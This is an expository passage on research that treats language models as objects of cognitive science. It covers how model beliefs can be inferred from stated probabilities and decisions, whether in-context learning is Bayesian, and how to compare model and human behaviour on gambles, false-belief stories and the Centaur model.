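The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players have secret roles, and judges whether a certain player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and judges which of two groups will have the higher average result.

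For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked for 16 answers in separate prompts. Three were reports of how likely the event was: a number, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice between five ranges of probability. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. The remaining 12 put four standards of evidence in three ways each. For instance, these three instructions should all lead to the same decision:

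- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent.
- Treat missing a case of the disease as four times as bad as screening a healthy patient.
- Accept a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

The model of these answers has one number z between 0 and 1 for each case. The probability of saying yes to decision j depends on z through

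log odds(yes to j) = αⱼ + βⱼ × log odds(z)

where log odds(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z), and βⱼ has to be positive, so that a higher belief always makes "yes" more likely. Suppose β is 2 and α is 2.77, which puts the tipping point at a belief of 20 per cent. A language model with a belief of 30 per cent would then recommend screening 75 per cent of the time, and one with a belief of 10 per cent would do so 16 per cent of the time. β works like the power in Luce's choice rule: the larger it is, the more closely the decisions follow a strict cut-off. For the numerical report, the equation is simpler. The stated probability varies at random around z.

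Smolin and Wilder estimated α, β and the other settings from some of the cases. For new cases, they used Bayes' rule to infer z from the three reports, then predicted the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and predicted the reports.

The predictions were good for the strongest of the nine models tested, such as GPT-5.6 Terra. When such a model gave different answers in two cases, the predictions ranked the cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weak models such as Gemma 3 4B, whose decisions depended only loosely on z. Adding a second hidden number or replacing the equation with a more flexible curve did not noticeably improve the predictions.

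These tests used kinds of questions that Smolin and Wilder had already seen the model answer in other cases. They next tried to predict decisions in a framing they had left out, for instance by fitting the equation to thresholds and costs and then predicting bets. To do this, they gave all the framings the same α and β and put in the threshold τ that the instructions implied:

log odds(yes) = α + β × [log odds(z) − log odds(τ)]

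They also fitted the equation in two domains and tested it in the third, then combined the two tests by predicting answers to a new framing in a new domain. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and still explained about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For the weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than on familiar questions.

Asking a model to state a probability was an efficient way to measure z. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers.

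### How can incoherent answers come from a single belief?

Suppose a model's belief that a patient has kidney disease is z, but it states the probability of disease as z² and the probability of no disease as (1 − z)². If z is 0.6, it answers 0.36 and 0.16, which is incoherent because the two add up to 0.52 instead of 1. But an observer who knows the pattern can work out from the 0.36 that z is 0.6, and then predict the 0.16 exactly. Conversely, a model might always state probabilities that add up to 1 and then ignore them when deciding whom to screen.

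Smolin and Wilder found a milder version of the first case in the weaker models, which often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to recommend action under an equivalent threshold rule. Such a model might put the probability of disease at 30 per cent and recommend screening under the 20 per cent rule, but refuse the matching bet. Although these answers conflict, the model's belief still predicts its choices if it regularly accepts the bet above 40 per cent and refuses it below. These differences between framings had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

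Smolin and Wilder build on *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which introduced the idea that a belief can guide decisions without obeying the rules of probability. The paper instead requires that a higher belief make the matching action more likely, and that the belief contain everything the model knows about the outcome that affects its decision. Smolin and Wilder checked the second condition by testing whether a model's decision helps predict who really has the disease once z is known. For capable models, it helped very little.

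The exact value of z is less certain than its usefulness for prediction. Smolin and Wilder fix its scale by assuming that the stated probability equals z on average. If a model acted on a belief of 40 per cent but always stated 20 per cent, they would estimate z as 20 per cent and conclude that the model decides at a lower threshold than it does. Psychologists have the same difficulty separating a person's beliefs from the response rule.

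A sceptic could also point out that a medical scorecard would do well on this test. Such a scorecard adds up points for age and blood pressure and recommends screening above a certain total. Smolin and Wilder concede that someone could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. They argue only that attributing beliefs to a model is a useful way to predict what it will do. The models' success with new framings supports this, because someone would have to specify how a scorecard should turn a bet into a cut-off, while the language models worked this out from the prompt.

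The study also tests only one uncertain fact at a time. A model whose hidden beliefs were 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for both together could pass all of its tests, even though those beliefs are incoherent. Potash's tests do compare probabilities for different facts, but they rely on the probabilities a model states, not on its decisions. No experiment here uses decisions to test whether a model's beliefs about different facts are coherent.

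A model's belief about a single fact can also differ from one conversation to another. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases in each domain. For each case, they sampled five separate passages of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from which passage preceded them. Answers after one passage still helped predict answers after another, so some of the belief must come from the network's weights and the case itself. But predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same passage.

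## Do language models learn from a prompt as a Bayesian reasoner would?

Language models learn from a prompt approximately as a Bayesian reasoner would. A model can adapt to examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. On simple tasks, its predictions are often close to a Bayesian reasoner's. But they also depend on the order of the examples when order should make no difference, and they can drift when the model continues from its own output.

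Researchers who call in-context learning Bayesian may mean that every prediction equals the one Bayes' rule would give for some prior and likelihood, or only that the predictions come close to this on average. Or they may mean that the network computes its predictions by representing a posterior and using it. Predictions that are close on average may not be exact, and even exact predictions wouldn't establish how the network computes them.

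### A prompt as evidence about a hidden concept

Consider the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was". GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, gave "Polish" the highest probability, although nobody had trained it to work out tasks from examples. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the prompt acts as evidence about a hidden concept, roughly the kind of text the model is reading. The probability of a continuation y after a prompt x is then

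p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x)

where the sum runs over the concepts c. (Strictly, the first factor also depends on the prompt, because the answer has to fit Marie Curie.) This is the same sum that predicts people's responses in a Bayesian model of cognition, with concepts in place of hypotheses. As *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out, a concept can be anything from a writing style to the parameters of a regression problem.

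Suppose there are only two concepts, texts that follow a name with a nationality and texts that usually follow it with an occupation, with prior probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The right nationality comes next with probability 0.6 in the nationality texts and 0.1 in the occupation texts. Each example in the prompt then multiplies the odds of a nationality text by six:

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of a nationality text | Probability of "Polish" |
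|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Xie and colleagues offer an explanation of why training on text would produce this behaviour. They assume that each training document begins with a random choice of concept. A hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step, then generates the text, and the concept sets the probability of each move. A network has to infer the concept from the text so far to predict such documents well. The theory also assumes that the network fits the training distribution perfectly and that the training data include the concept behind the prompt.

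Prompts don't look like training documents. A biography might go from a nationality to an occupation, but it would rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", as a prompt can. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's best guess still becomes as accurate as possible as the number of examples grows, if each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural jumps obscure. If the concepts are too similar for that, longer examples still reduce the error.

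Small networks trained on artificial documents of this kind learned from examples in their prompts, and this ability depended on the concepts in the training data. They were also sensitive to the order of the examples and sometimes did better with no examples than with a few. Real training text isn't a mixture of hidden Markov models, so the proof shows one way in-context learning could arise but doesn't establish that it arose this way in GPT-3.

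### Two tests of Bayesian learning

Suppose the examples in the prompt are flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The flips are independent once the bias is fixed, so their order carries no information. A model's predictions are exchangeable if it gives a sequence of flips the same probability in any order. The predictions of a Bayesian reasoner who knows this about the flips are always exchangeable. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the converse, that any predictor that is exchangeable for sequences of every length makes the same predictions as a Bayesian with some prior over the coin's bias.

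The martingale test is easier to run. It requires today's prediction to equal the average of tomorrow's possible predictions. With a uniform prior and three heads in four flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.667. If that flip lands heads, the next prediction rises to 5/7, and if it lands tails, it falls to 4/7. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 0.667

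Each coin flip changes a Bayesian's prediction, but they can't expect it to change in a particular direction. If they expected to be more confident of heads tomorrow, they should be more confident already.

Exchangeable predictions always pass the martingale test, but other predictions can pass it too. For example, a predictor could start with a 0.5 probability of heads and move a tenth of the way toward 1 after each heads and toward 0 after each tails. Its prediction doesn't change on average, so it passes the test. But it predicts 0.495 after heads then tails and 0.505 after tails then heads, so its predictions depend on the order of the results and aren't exchangeable.

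A model can pass both tests and still have a prior that isn't sensible. For example, a model might use the proportion of heads seen so far as its predicted probability of heads. After three heads in four flips, it predicts 0.75. Its next prediction will be 0.8 if the fifth flip is heads and 0.6 if it is tails, so the average is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75. The order of the flips doesn't change its predictions. The same copying drove GPT-4o-mini's chains of coin flips to all heads or all tails.

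Someone who follows Bayes' rule could also fail these tests. Both assume independent flips, and a person who suspects a hidden pattern in the flips might therefore pay attention to order.

### Do language models pass?

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) reports martingale tests on six models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4. In one experiment, each model was given 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the time, then generated more flips. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian when they generated 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more frequent when they generated 100.

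The models did worse on other data. When they saw 100 numbers from a bell curve and generated 50 more, all the models tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were sentences about whether patients had a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in language models is not Bayesian in general.

They illustrate why this matters with a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. The invented results add no new information, so on average they shouldn't change the predicted outcome. If they do, the model has in effect treated its own output as new evidence.

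Long continuations are a severe test, however, because small errors accumulate, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step has a 22 per cent chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance within 100. They therefore relied mainly on shorter continuations, where failures are harder to attribute to accumulated errors. But failing this kind of test doesn't show how far a typical prediction is from the Bayesian one.

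### What do the violations cost?

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models aren't exactly Bayesian and measure, in bits, how much accuracy the models lose. A prediction that gave probability q to what happened has a loss of −log₂ q bits, so the loss is one bit when the probability was one half and smaller when it was higher.

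Suppose a Bayesian reasoner gives heads a probability of 0.667, while a model gives it 0.60 when the earlier flips appear in one order and 0.73 when they appear in another. If 0.667 is correct, the Bayesian's average log loss is 0.918 bits per flip, and the model's is about 0.014 bits higher. The model's two predictions average 0.665, which is almost exactly right, so nearly all of the extra loss comes from the order. Chlon and colleagues prove that the loss always splits into the error of the averaged prediction and an additional loss from using a single order.

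After 256 flips, the extra cost was 0.020 bits per flip for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-14B, two open models from 2024. With four possible symbols instead of two, it was 0.039 and 0.022. (These figures include a small correction that prevents any probability from being zero.)

With that much data, though, copying the observed proportions works about as well as Bayes' rule. Short sequences are more informative because the two methods' predictions differ more. After four heads in a row, copying gives tails a probability of zero, while a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives it one in six. In the version with four symbols, the smaller model's averaged predictions after four examples were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the observed proportions. After 256 examples, the difference was 0.001 bits.

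The order effects come at least partly from how these networks track position. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at each example in the prompt, the variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21, although the predictions became slightly worse. Small networks they trained without position information showed essentially no order effects.

These results are compatible with the failures that Falck and colleagues found. Chlon and colleagues mostly measured a single prediction after given data, whereas in the martingale tests the models built on their own output. A model can be close to Bayesian at each step and still drift away from Bayesian behavior over many steps.

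### Does the drift stop?

A language model's average predictions often drift when it answers an ordinary question repeatedly. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one prompt, using 50 questions sampled from three benchmarks. In their main illustration, Llama's average probabilities for the options drifted over about the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting the prompt with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the early drift, as did fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

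Kim and colleagues' accuracy results cast doubt on their suggestion that the settled probabilities are the model's true belief. On one benchmark of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78 per cent of the time when asked directly, but only 50 per cent when they took its answer from a long run that began without the five independent answers. When the run included those answers, accuracy was again 78 per cent. The probabilities would also settle if the model started copying its own earlier answers, just as copying the proportion of heads passes the martingale test. Kim and colleagues treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference, and found that satisfying it more closely did not always improve calibration.

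### When does training produce Bayesian predictions?

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, derive Bayesian behaviour from conditions on the training data and the network. They begin by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts. Suppose a network has seen three heads in four flips and estimates the coin's bias at 0.70. With a uniform prior, the expected squared error is

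0.0317 + (0.70 − 0.667)² = 0.033

The first part is the variance of the posterior, which even a perfect Bayesian can reduce only by seeing more flips. The second part, the Bayes gap, measures how far the network is from the Bayesian prediction, and training can reduce it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theory puts an upper bound on the average gap of

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

where N is the number of training prompts, p the number of examples in each, m the number of features the network learns, d the dimension of one example, and α a measure of how smoothly the Bayesian prediction varies with the data. More features allow a closer approximation but require more training data.

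The theorem assumes that the examples in a prompt are independent, that the tasks come from the same mixture in training and in use, and that the network gives every example equal attention. The last assumption makes the order of the examples irrelevant, so the theorem can't explain the order effects in real language models. In experiments, Wakayama and Suzuki used the ordinary GPT-2 architecture instead. After enough training on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression problems, the network followed the Bayesian predictor closely and needed only a few examples to identify the type of problem.

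### Memorising the training tasks or generalising

A network can be Bayesian with respect to different priors. Suppose its training data contain only two coins, which land heads 20 and 90 per cent of the time. After three heads in four flips, a predictor that has memorised the two coins gives a probability of 0.84 that the next flip is heads. A predictor that starts by treating every bias as equally likely gives 0.67. The memorising predictor is more accurate on the training coins but less accurate on new ones.

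Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predict whether a network will memorise its training tasks or generalise beyond them. They trained small networks on three kinds of problem: drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification. Networks that saw few different tasks soon memorised them. Those that saw an intermediate number generalised at first and memorised later, and those that saw many kept generalising for much longer.

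The explanation is a rational analysis of training itself. It treats the two predictors as hypotheses and gives the log odds of memorising over generalising as

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training data, and ΔK is how much more complex it is. The α here is unrelated to the one in the previous formula. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues measured the compressed size of the code and data that each predictor needs. The network's prediction should be a weighted average of the two predictors, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on memorising. When η is zero, the prediction for the coin is halfway between 0.84 and 0.67.

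Early in training N is small, so the simpler, generalising predictor dominates. The memorising predictor's advantage in fit grows with training and eventually outweighs its extra complexity. More training tasks make memorising more complex and so delay the switch. The training needed grows more than proportionally with the difference in complexity. If α were 0.5, doubling ΔK while ΔL stayed the same would quadruple it.

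The model has three fitted constants: α, γ and a third that sets how heavily complexity counts. It predicted the networks' outputs very well, including in conditions that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used for fitting. On average, R² was 0.97 for regression, rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and agreement was 0.92 for classification. Wider networks memorised more, which the model captured as a smaller penalty for complexity.

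Some researchers had called the generalising networks non-Bayesian, because the correct prior for the training data covers only the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the useful question is which assumptions would make the behaviour Bayesian. Critics of Bayesian psychology have complained that almost any behaviour can be made to look Bayesian this way, but here the assumptions led to new predictions that proved accurate. The main limitation is that, although two predictors were enough to describe these small networks, nobody has a comparable list for a language model trained on internet text.

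### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

If ordinary training doesn't make a language model Bayesian enough, researchers can train it on a Bayesian reasoner's answers. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) does this with a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the simulated user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each of the 624 possible users has a fixed set of preferences.

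An exact Bayesian assistant starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each round it rules out those who would have chosen a different flight. By the final round, it recommends the right flight 81 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Most of the untrained language models hardly improved after the first round, and asking them to reason step by step or giving them 30 rounds made no meaningful difference. People, tested on a subset of the users, were right 47 per cent of the time.

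Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three models in two ways. One version learned to imitate the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, and the other learned from the flights the users actually preferred. These are the accuracies in the final round:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 37% | 61% | 76% |
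| Llama 3 (8B) | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 37% | 53% | 68% |

A Bayesian teacher that is often wrong works better than a teacher that is always right, because the correct answer in the early rounds depends on preferences that nobody could yet infer. The Bayesian's answer is always the best guess from the evidence so far, so a model that imitates it has a consistent rule to learn.

The improvement carried over to other versions of the flight task, to hotel recommendations, and to web shopping with real products, where an exact Bayesian model would be hard to write down. All of these tasks involve guessing someone's preferences from earlier choices, so the transfer is weaker evidence that the models would reason better about other subjects, such as coins or diseases.

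### Does the network compute a posterior?

As *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* notes, a network could be Bayes-optimal even if it runs something like gradient descent, a step-by-step method for reducing error, because optimality concerns average performance over tasks.

Researchers have to look at a network's activations to find out which method it uses. In the coin task, Chlon and colleagues could read the number of flips and the number of heads from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B almost perfectly. They then copied the part of the activations that carried this information from one prompt into another with different counts. At one layer, this moved the prediction 88 per cent of the way to the one for the first prompt, while copying random parts had almost no effect. This shows that the network uses the counts, but copying proportions requires them just as Bayesian reasoning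 does, so it doesn't show that the network represents a posterior over the coin's bias.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked for the posterior in the models from the flight task, focusing on Gemma 2. The version trained on the Bayesian assistant's answers agreed with the assistant in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 69 per cent for the version trained on correct answers. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version. When the Bayesian-trained version disagreed with the assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52 per cent and its last choice 17 per cent.

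The middle layers of both versions also contained information about the user's preferences. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained simple models, called probes, to recover the assistant's beliefs from the activations, and the probes were more accurate on the Bayesian-trained version. But the network's choices were not closer to the assistant's when the recovered beliefs were closer, which can happen because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use.

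They therefore changed the beliefs inside the network. Injecting a particular prior about the user shifted the Bayesian-trained version's recommendations to some extent, although no single token or layer explained the shift. They also fed each version's recovered beliefs into the exact Bayesian assistant. The Bayesian-trained version was about as accurate as its beliefs allowed, while the other version's recommendations did not use all the information in its beliefs. When the other version was given the Bayesian-trained version's beliefs, it agreed with the assistant more often than before, but still less often than the Bayesian-trained version did. Part of the advantage of Bayesian training therefore seems to come from how the network turns its beliefs into a choice.

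## How can people and language models be compared fairly?

In a fair comparison, researchers give people and language models the same stimuli and response options, fit the same cognitive model to each separately, and check that it fits both before comparing priors or parameters. If the cognitive model describes people well but a language model badly, neither the language model's estimated prior nor its distance from the human prior has a clear meaning.

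*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) divides such comparisons into four stages. In the first, researchers turn the human task into input the model can take. For example, Raven's matrices are puzzles in which people complete a grid of shapes. Researchers have adapted them for language models by replacing each shape with digits that encode its type, size and colour. The text version has to keep the relations between the shapes and the tempting wrong options, because otherwise the model is solving a different puzzle from the one people solve.

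The second stage is to choose a linking hypothesis, an assumption about which language model output corresponds to which human measurement. An answer sampled from the model might correspond to one person's choice, the improbability it assigns to a word might correspond to the time people take to read that word, or the length of its written reasoning might correspond to a person's response time. The linking hypothesis plays the same role as the response rule in a Bayesian model. A language model can look human under one linking hypothesis but not under another.

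In the third stage, researchers compare the answers, especially in the conditions that the original experiment used to tell theories apart. In the fourth, they repeat the comparison with other language models, or altered versions of the same one, to find out which features the resemblance depends on.

### Averages and distributions

A language model that always predicts the 50-year-old man will live to 80 has the same median answer as people who sample from their posterior. The model might have the same posterior but a different response rule, or it might repeat a figure for average life expectancy.

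Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, calls inferring shared mechanisms from matching answers the "alignment as explanation" fallacy. A good way to avoid it is to change the problem and see whether the answers change as they should. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) does this with the St Petersburg game, in which a coin is flipped until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every flip. If the prize starts at $2, each possible flip adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, yet people will pay only a modest amount to play. A language model that offers $10 gives a similar answer. But if the game stopped after three flips, it would be worth $3 on average, and a model that still offered $10 would only be reproducing a typical human answer to the original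 game.

Comparing whole distributions is more informative than comparing averages, but researchers partly control the spread of a language model's answers through the temperature. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If each answer about the 50-year-old man is a single token, and the network's own probabilities exactly match the answers of people who sample, the temperature has this effect:

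| Temperature | Answers of 60 | Answers of 80 | Answers of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 62% | 10% |
| 1 | 32% | 48% | 19% |
| 2 | 33% | 41% | 26% |

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 is the same as applying the squaring rule. A researcher who forgot this and assumed plain sampling would conclude that the language model has a different prior from people, although the only difference is the temperature the researcher chose. Choosing the temperature that best matches people doesn't help, because that choice produces part of the match. It is safer to read the probabilities directly, or to sample at a temperature of 1.

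### A thousand runs and a thousand people

Suppose 1,000 people choose between a safe option and a gamble, and later face the same choice again. Half always choose the safe option and half always gamble, so each option gets 50 per cent of the choices both times and everyone repeats their first choice. Now suppose a language model chooses the safe option with probability 0.5, and a researcher runs it 2,000 times and sorts the runs into pairs. Each option again gets about 50 per cent of the choices, but the two choices match in only about half of the pairs, because the runs differ only by chance and not in the lasting way that the people do.

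Extra runs therefore give a more precise estimate of one language model's response distribution. Extra participants can show how people in general behave, but showing how models in general behave requires testing many models. Even those aren't fully independent if they come from the same company or learned from similar text.

It also isn't clear whether one output should count as one person's answer. Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, contrasts the view that outputs are samples resembling individuals' answers with the view that each output is more like a summary of what a population knows. On the second view, researchers who treat outputs as individuals will get a biased picture of how people vary. Some researchers try to restore the variety by telling a language model to answer as different kinds of people, but Shah and colleagues report that the findings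 conflict.

### Prompts, memory and training

People and language models can face different tasks even when the wording is identical. A person who answers forty questions in a row remembers the earlier ones, but a language model that gets each question in a new prompt has no access to them. To match the conditions, researchers can include the earlier questions and answers in the prompt or ask each person only one question. The order of the answer options also affects some language models far more than people, so researchers should vary it for both.

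A language model's training data may also include the experiment. Famous problems appear in textbooks, often with the correct answer or the typical human mistake, and a model that gives either may only be repeating what it memorised. Ong notes that trivial changes, such as new names or a different word order, can spoil a model's performance, which would make sense if it had memorised the original.

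Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Ku and colleagues apply this distinction to language models, whose failures may come from the phrasing of a question or the method of scoring. Ong points out that a model's success is therefore more informative than its failure. If a model that learned only from text can do something without having memorised the answers, then learning from text is enough for that ability. If it can't, very little follows, because a better model may succeed next year.

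### Choosing between gambles

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave language models 9,831 problems that people had already answered, such as choosing between $5 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of $7. In this example, the certain $5 has the higher expected value, since the gamble is worth $3.50 on average. They asked the models to predict what a person would choose, predict the proportion of people choosing each option, and make the choice themselves. The results were similar for all three tasks.

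When GPT-4-Turbo predicted people's choices without writing out any reasoning, its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the option of higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. These correlations are similar even though people and the model departed from expected value in different ways. People do so systematically, for example by gambling on unlikely large gains, whereas GPT-4-Turbo's answers were noisy and often consistent with ignoring the probabilities.

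When the model wrote out its reasoning, the correlation rose to 0.93. The model now predicted that people would nearly always maximise expected value, which they don't. The correlation between its predictions and people's actual choices rose only from 0.58 to 0.63. A researcher who used these predictions to plan an experiment or a policy would be assuming that people are much more rational than they are.

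Yet the same models closely resembled people on a related task, which was to judge how strongly someone's choice between bags of sweets suggested a liking for a certain sweet. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing, its ranking of 47 such choices had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. People also tend to interpret others' choices as rational, even though their own often aren't. So these models resemble people interpreting choices more than people making them, and a study with only one of the two tasks would not have shown this.

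Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, followed the full procedure with 20 newer models and 360 people. Both groups chose between the same gambles, based on three pairs, and each language model answered every version ten times at a temperature of 1. Ge and colleagues then fitted a four-parameter version of prospect theory, a standard model of risky choice, separately to people and to each language model. σ describes the attitude to risk, where 1 is neutral and lower values mean caution. γ describes how far the chooser distorts probabilities, where 1 means no distortion. The two βs, one for gains and one for losses, describe how consistently the chooser takes the better option, on a scale from 0.01 (almost random) to 1,000.

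| Chooser | σ | γ | β for gains | β for losses | Correlation between fitted model and choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 221 | 244 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

People and GPT-5.1 have the same σ and nearly the same γ, but they behave very differently. GPT-5.1 almost always takes the option with the higher expected value. People's choices correlated only 0.14 with that rule, and at most 0.42 with the choices of any leading language model. In this fit, the difference lies in the βs, which need careful interpretation because Ge and colleagues pooled all 360 people. A β of 0.01 could mean that each person chose at random between losses, or that people had firm but opposite preferences.

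The parameters also depend on how the researcher writes the model. A more common version of prospect theory fitted the choices about as well but gave people a σ of 0.04. If an amount x is worth x^σ and probabilities are undistorted, someone with a σ of 0.87 would swap a 50 per cent chance of $100 for about $45, while someone with a σ of 0.04 would swap it for less than a thousandth of a cent. People therefore appear to have the same attitude to risk as GPT-5.1 in one version and to be absurdly cautious in the other. The common version also has an identifiability problem, since questions that involve only losses can't separate dislike of losses from consistency. Ge and colleagues therefore advise against reading the parameters as precise estimates.

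Their broader finding doesn't depend on the parameters. Models trained for mathematical reasoning came close to maximising expected value, and the order and wording of the options hardly affected them. Order and wording both affected ordinary conversational models, which were much less rational overall but only slightly more like people. People's sensitivity to order and wording, however, was closer to that of the reasoning models.

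Averaging over language models can also be misleading, because models that differ from people in opposite directions could look human on average. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fits a different choice model and finds that GPT and Gemini were more risk-averse than people, while Claude and DeepSeek were strongly risk-seeking.

### Stories about false beliefs

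Psychologists use stories to test whether someone can keep track of a belief that differs from the facts. In one such story, John puts a book in a box, someone moves it to a basket while he is out of the room, and the person being tested has to say where John thinks the book is. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave stories like this to 41 language models with downloadable weights to find out how much of people's ability to do this could come from the statistics of language.

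The test used 192 short passages built from 12 scenarios. In half of them the character sees the object being moved, and in the other half the character does not. Each passage ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "John thinks the book is in the". Trott and colleagues measured the log odds each model gave to "box" over "basket". The human answers came from an earlier study in which 613 people each completed a single passage, so people, like the models, could not learn from one passage to the next.

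In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on what the character knew. The best models favoured the right location in 74.5 per cent of passages, compared with 82.7 per cent for people. Larger models tended to do better.

To test whether word probabilities account for people's answers, Trott and colleagues predicted each answer from a language model's log odds and some features of the passage, such as which location came first. They then added another predictor, whether the character had seen the move. This improved the prediction substantially for all 41 models, so people were responding to the character's knowledge in a way that the word probabilities didn't capture.

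Most of the models did match people on another effect. People chose the original location more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", perhaps because writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that turn out to be false. The size of the effect in people was close to the middle of the models' range. The statistics of language could therefore explain people's sensitivity to "thinks", but as these models learned them, they don't fully explain how people track what a character knows. Trott and colleagues left out the strongest commercial models, which might do better, so the result doesn't rule out learning this ability from text.

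### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues, including Griffiths, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict human choices. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, and trained the model to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. The resulting model, Centaur, has only 0.15 per cent more parameters than Llama.

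The main measure was the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the choices people made. For participants whose data were not used to train Centaur, it was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the individual experiments. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of 0.64, 0.56 and 0.57 for the choice a person made. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

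Centaur also did well on experiments that weren't in its training data. When a familiar task had a new cover story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships, Centaur scored 0.51, Llama 0.63 and the specialised model 0.61. On logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92.

The comparison with the specialised models was somewhat uneven. Binz and colleagues gave each of these models a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit them to each person separately. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts the specialised models at a disadvantage. Centaur could adapt to each person because its prompt included that person's earlier choices.

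Namazova and colleagues' main objection is that predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often for the first 50 rounds, and the other pays out more often for the next 50. A participant chooses the first machine for 54 rounds, notices the change, and chooses the second for the remaining 46. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right 98 times out of 99, but if it plays the game itself, it never switches machines.

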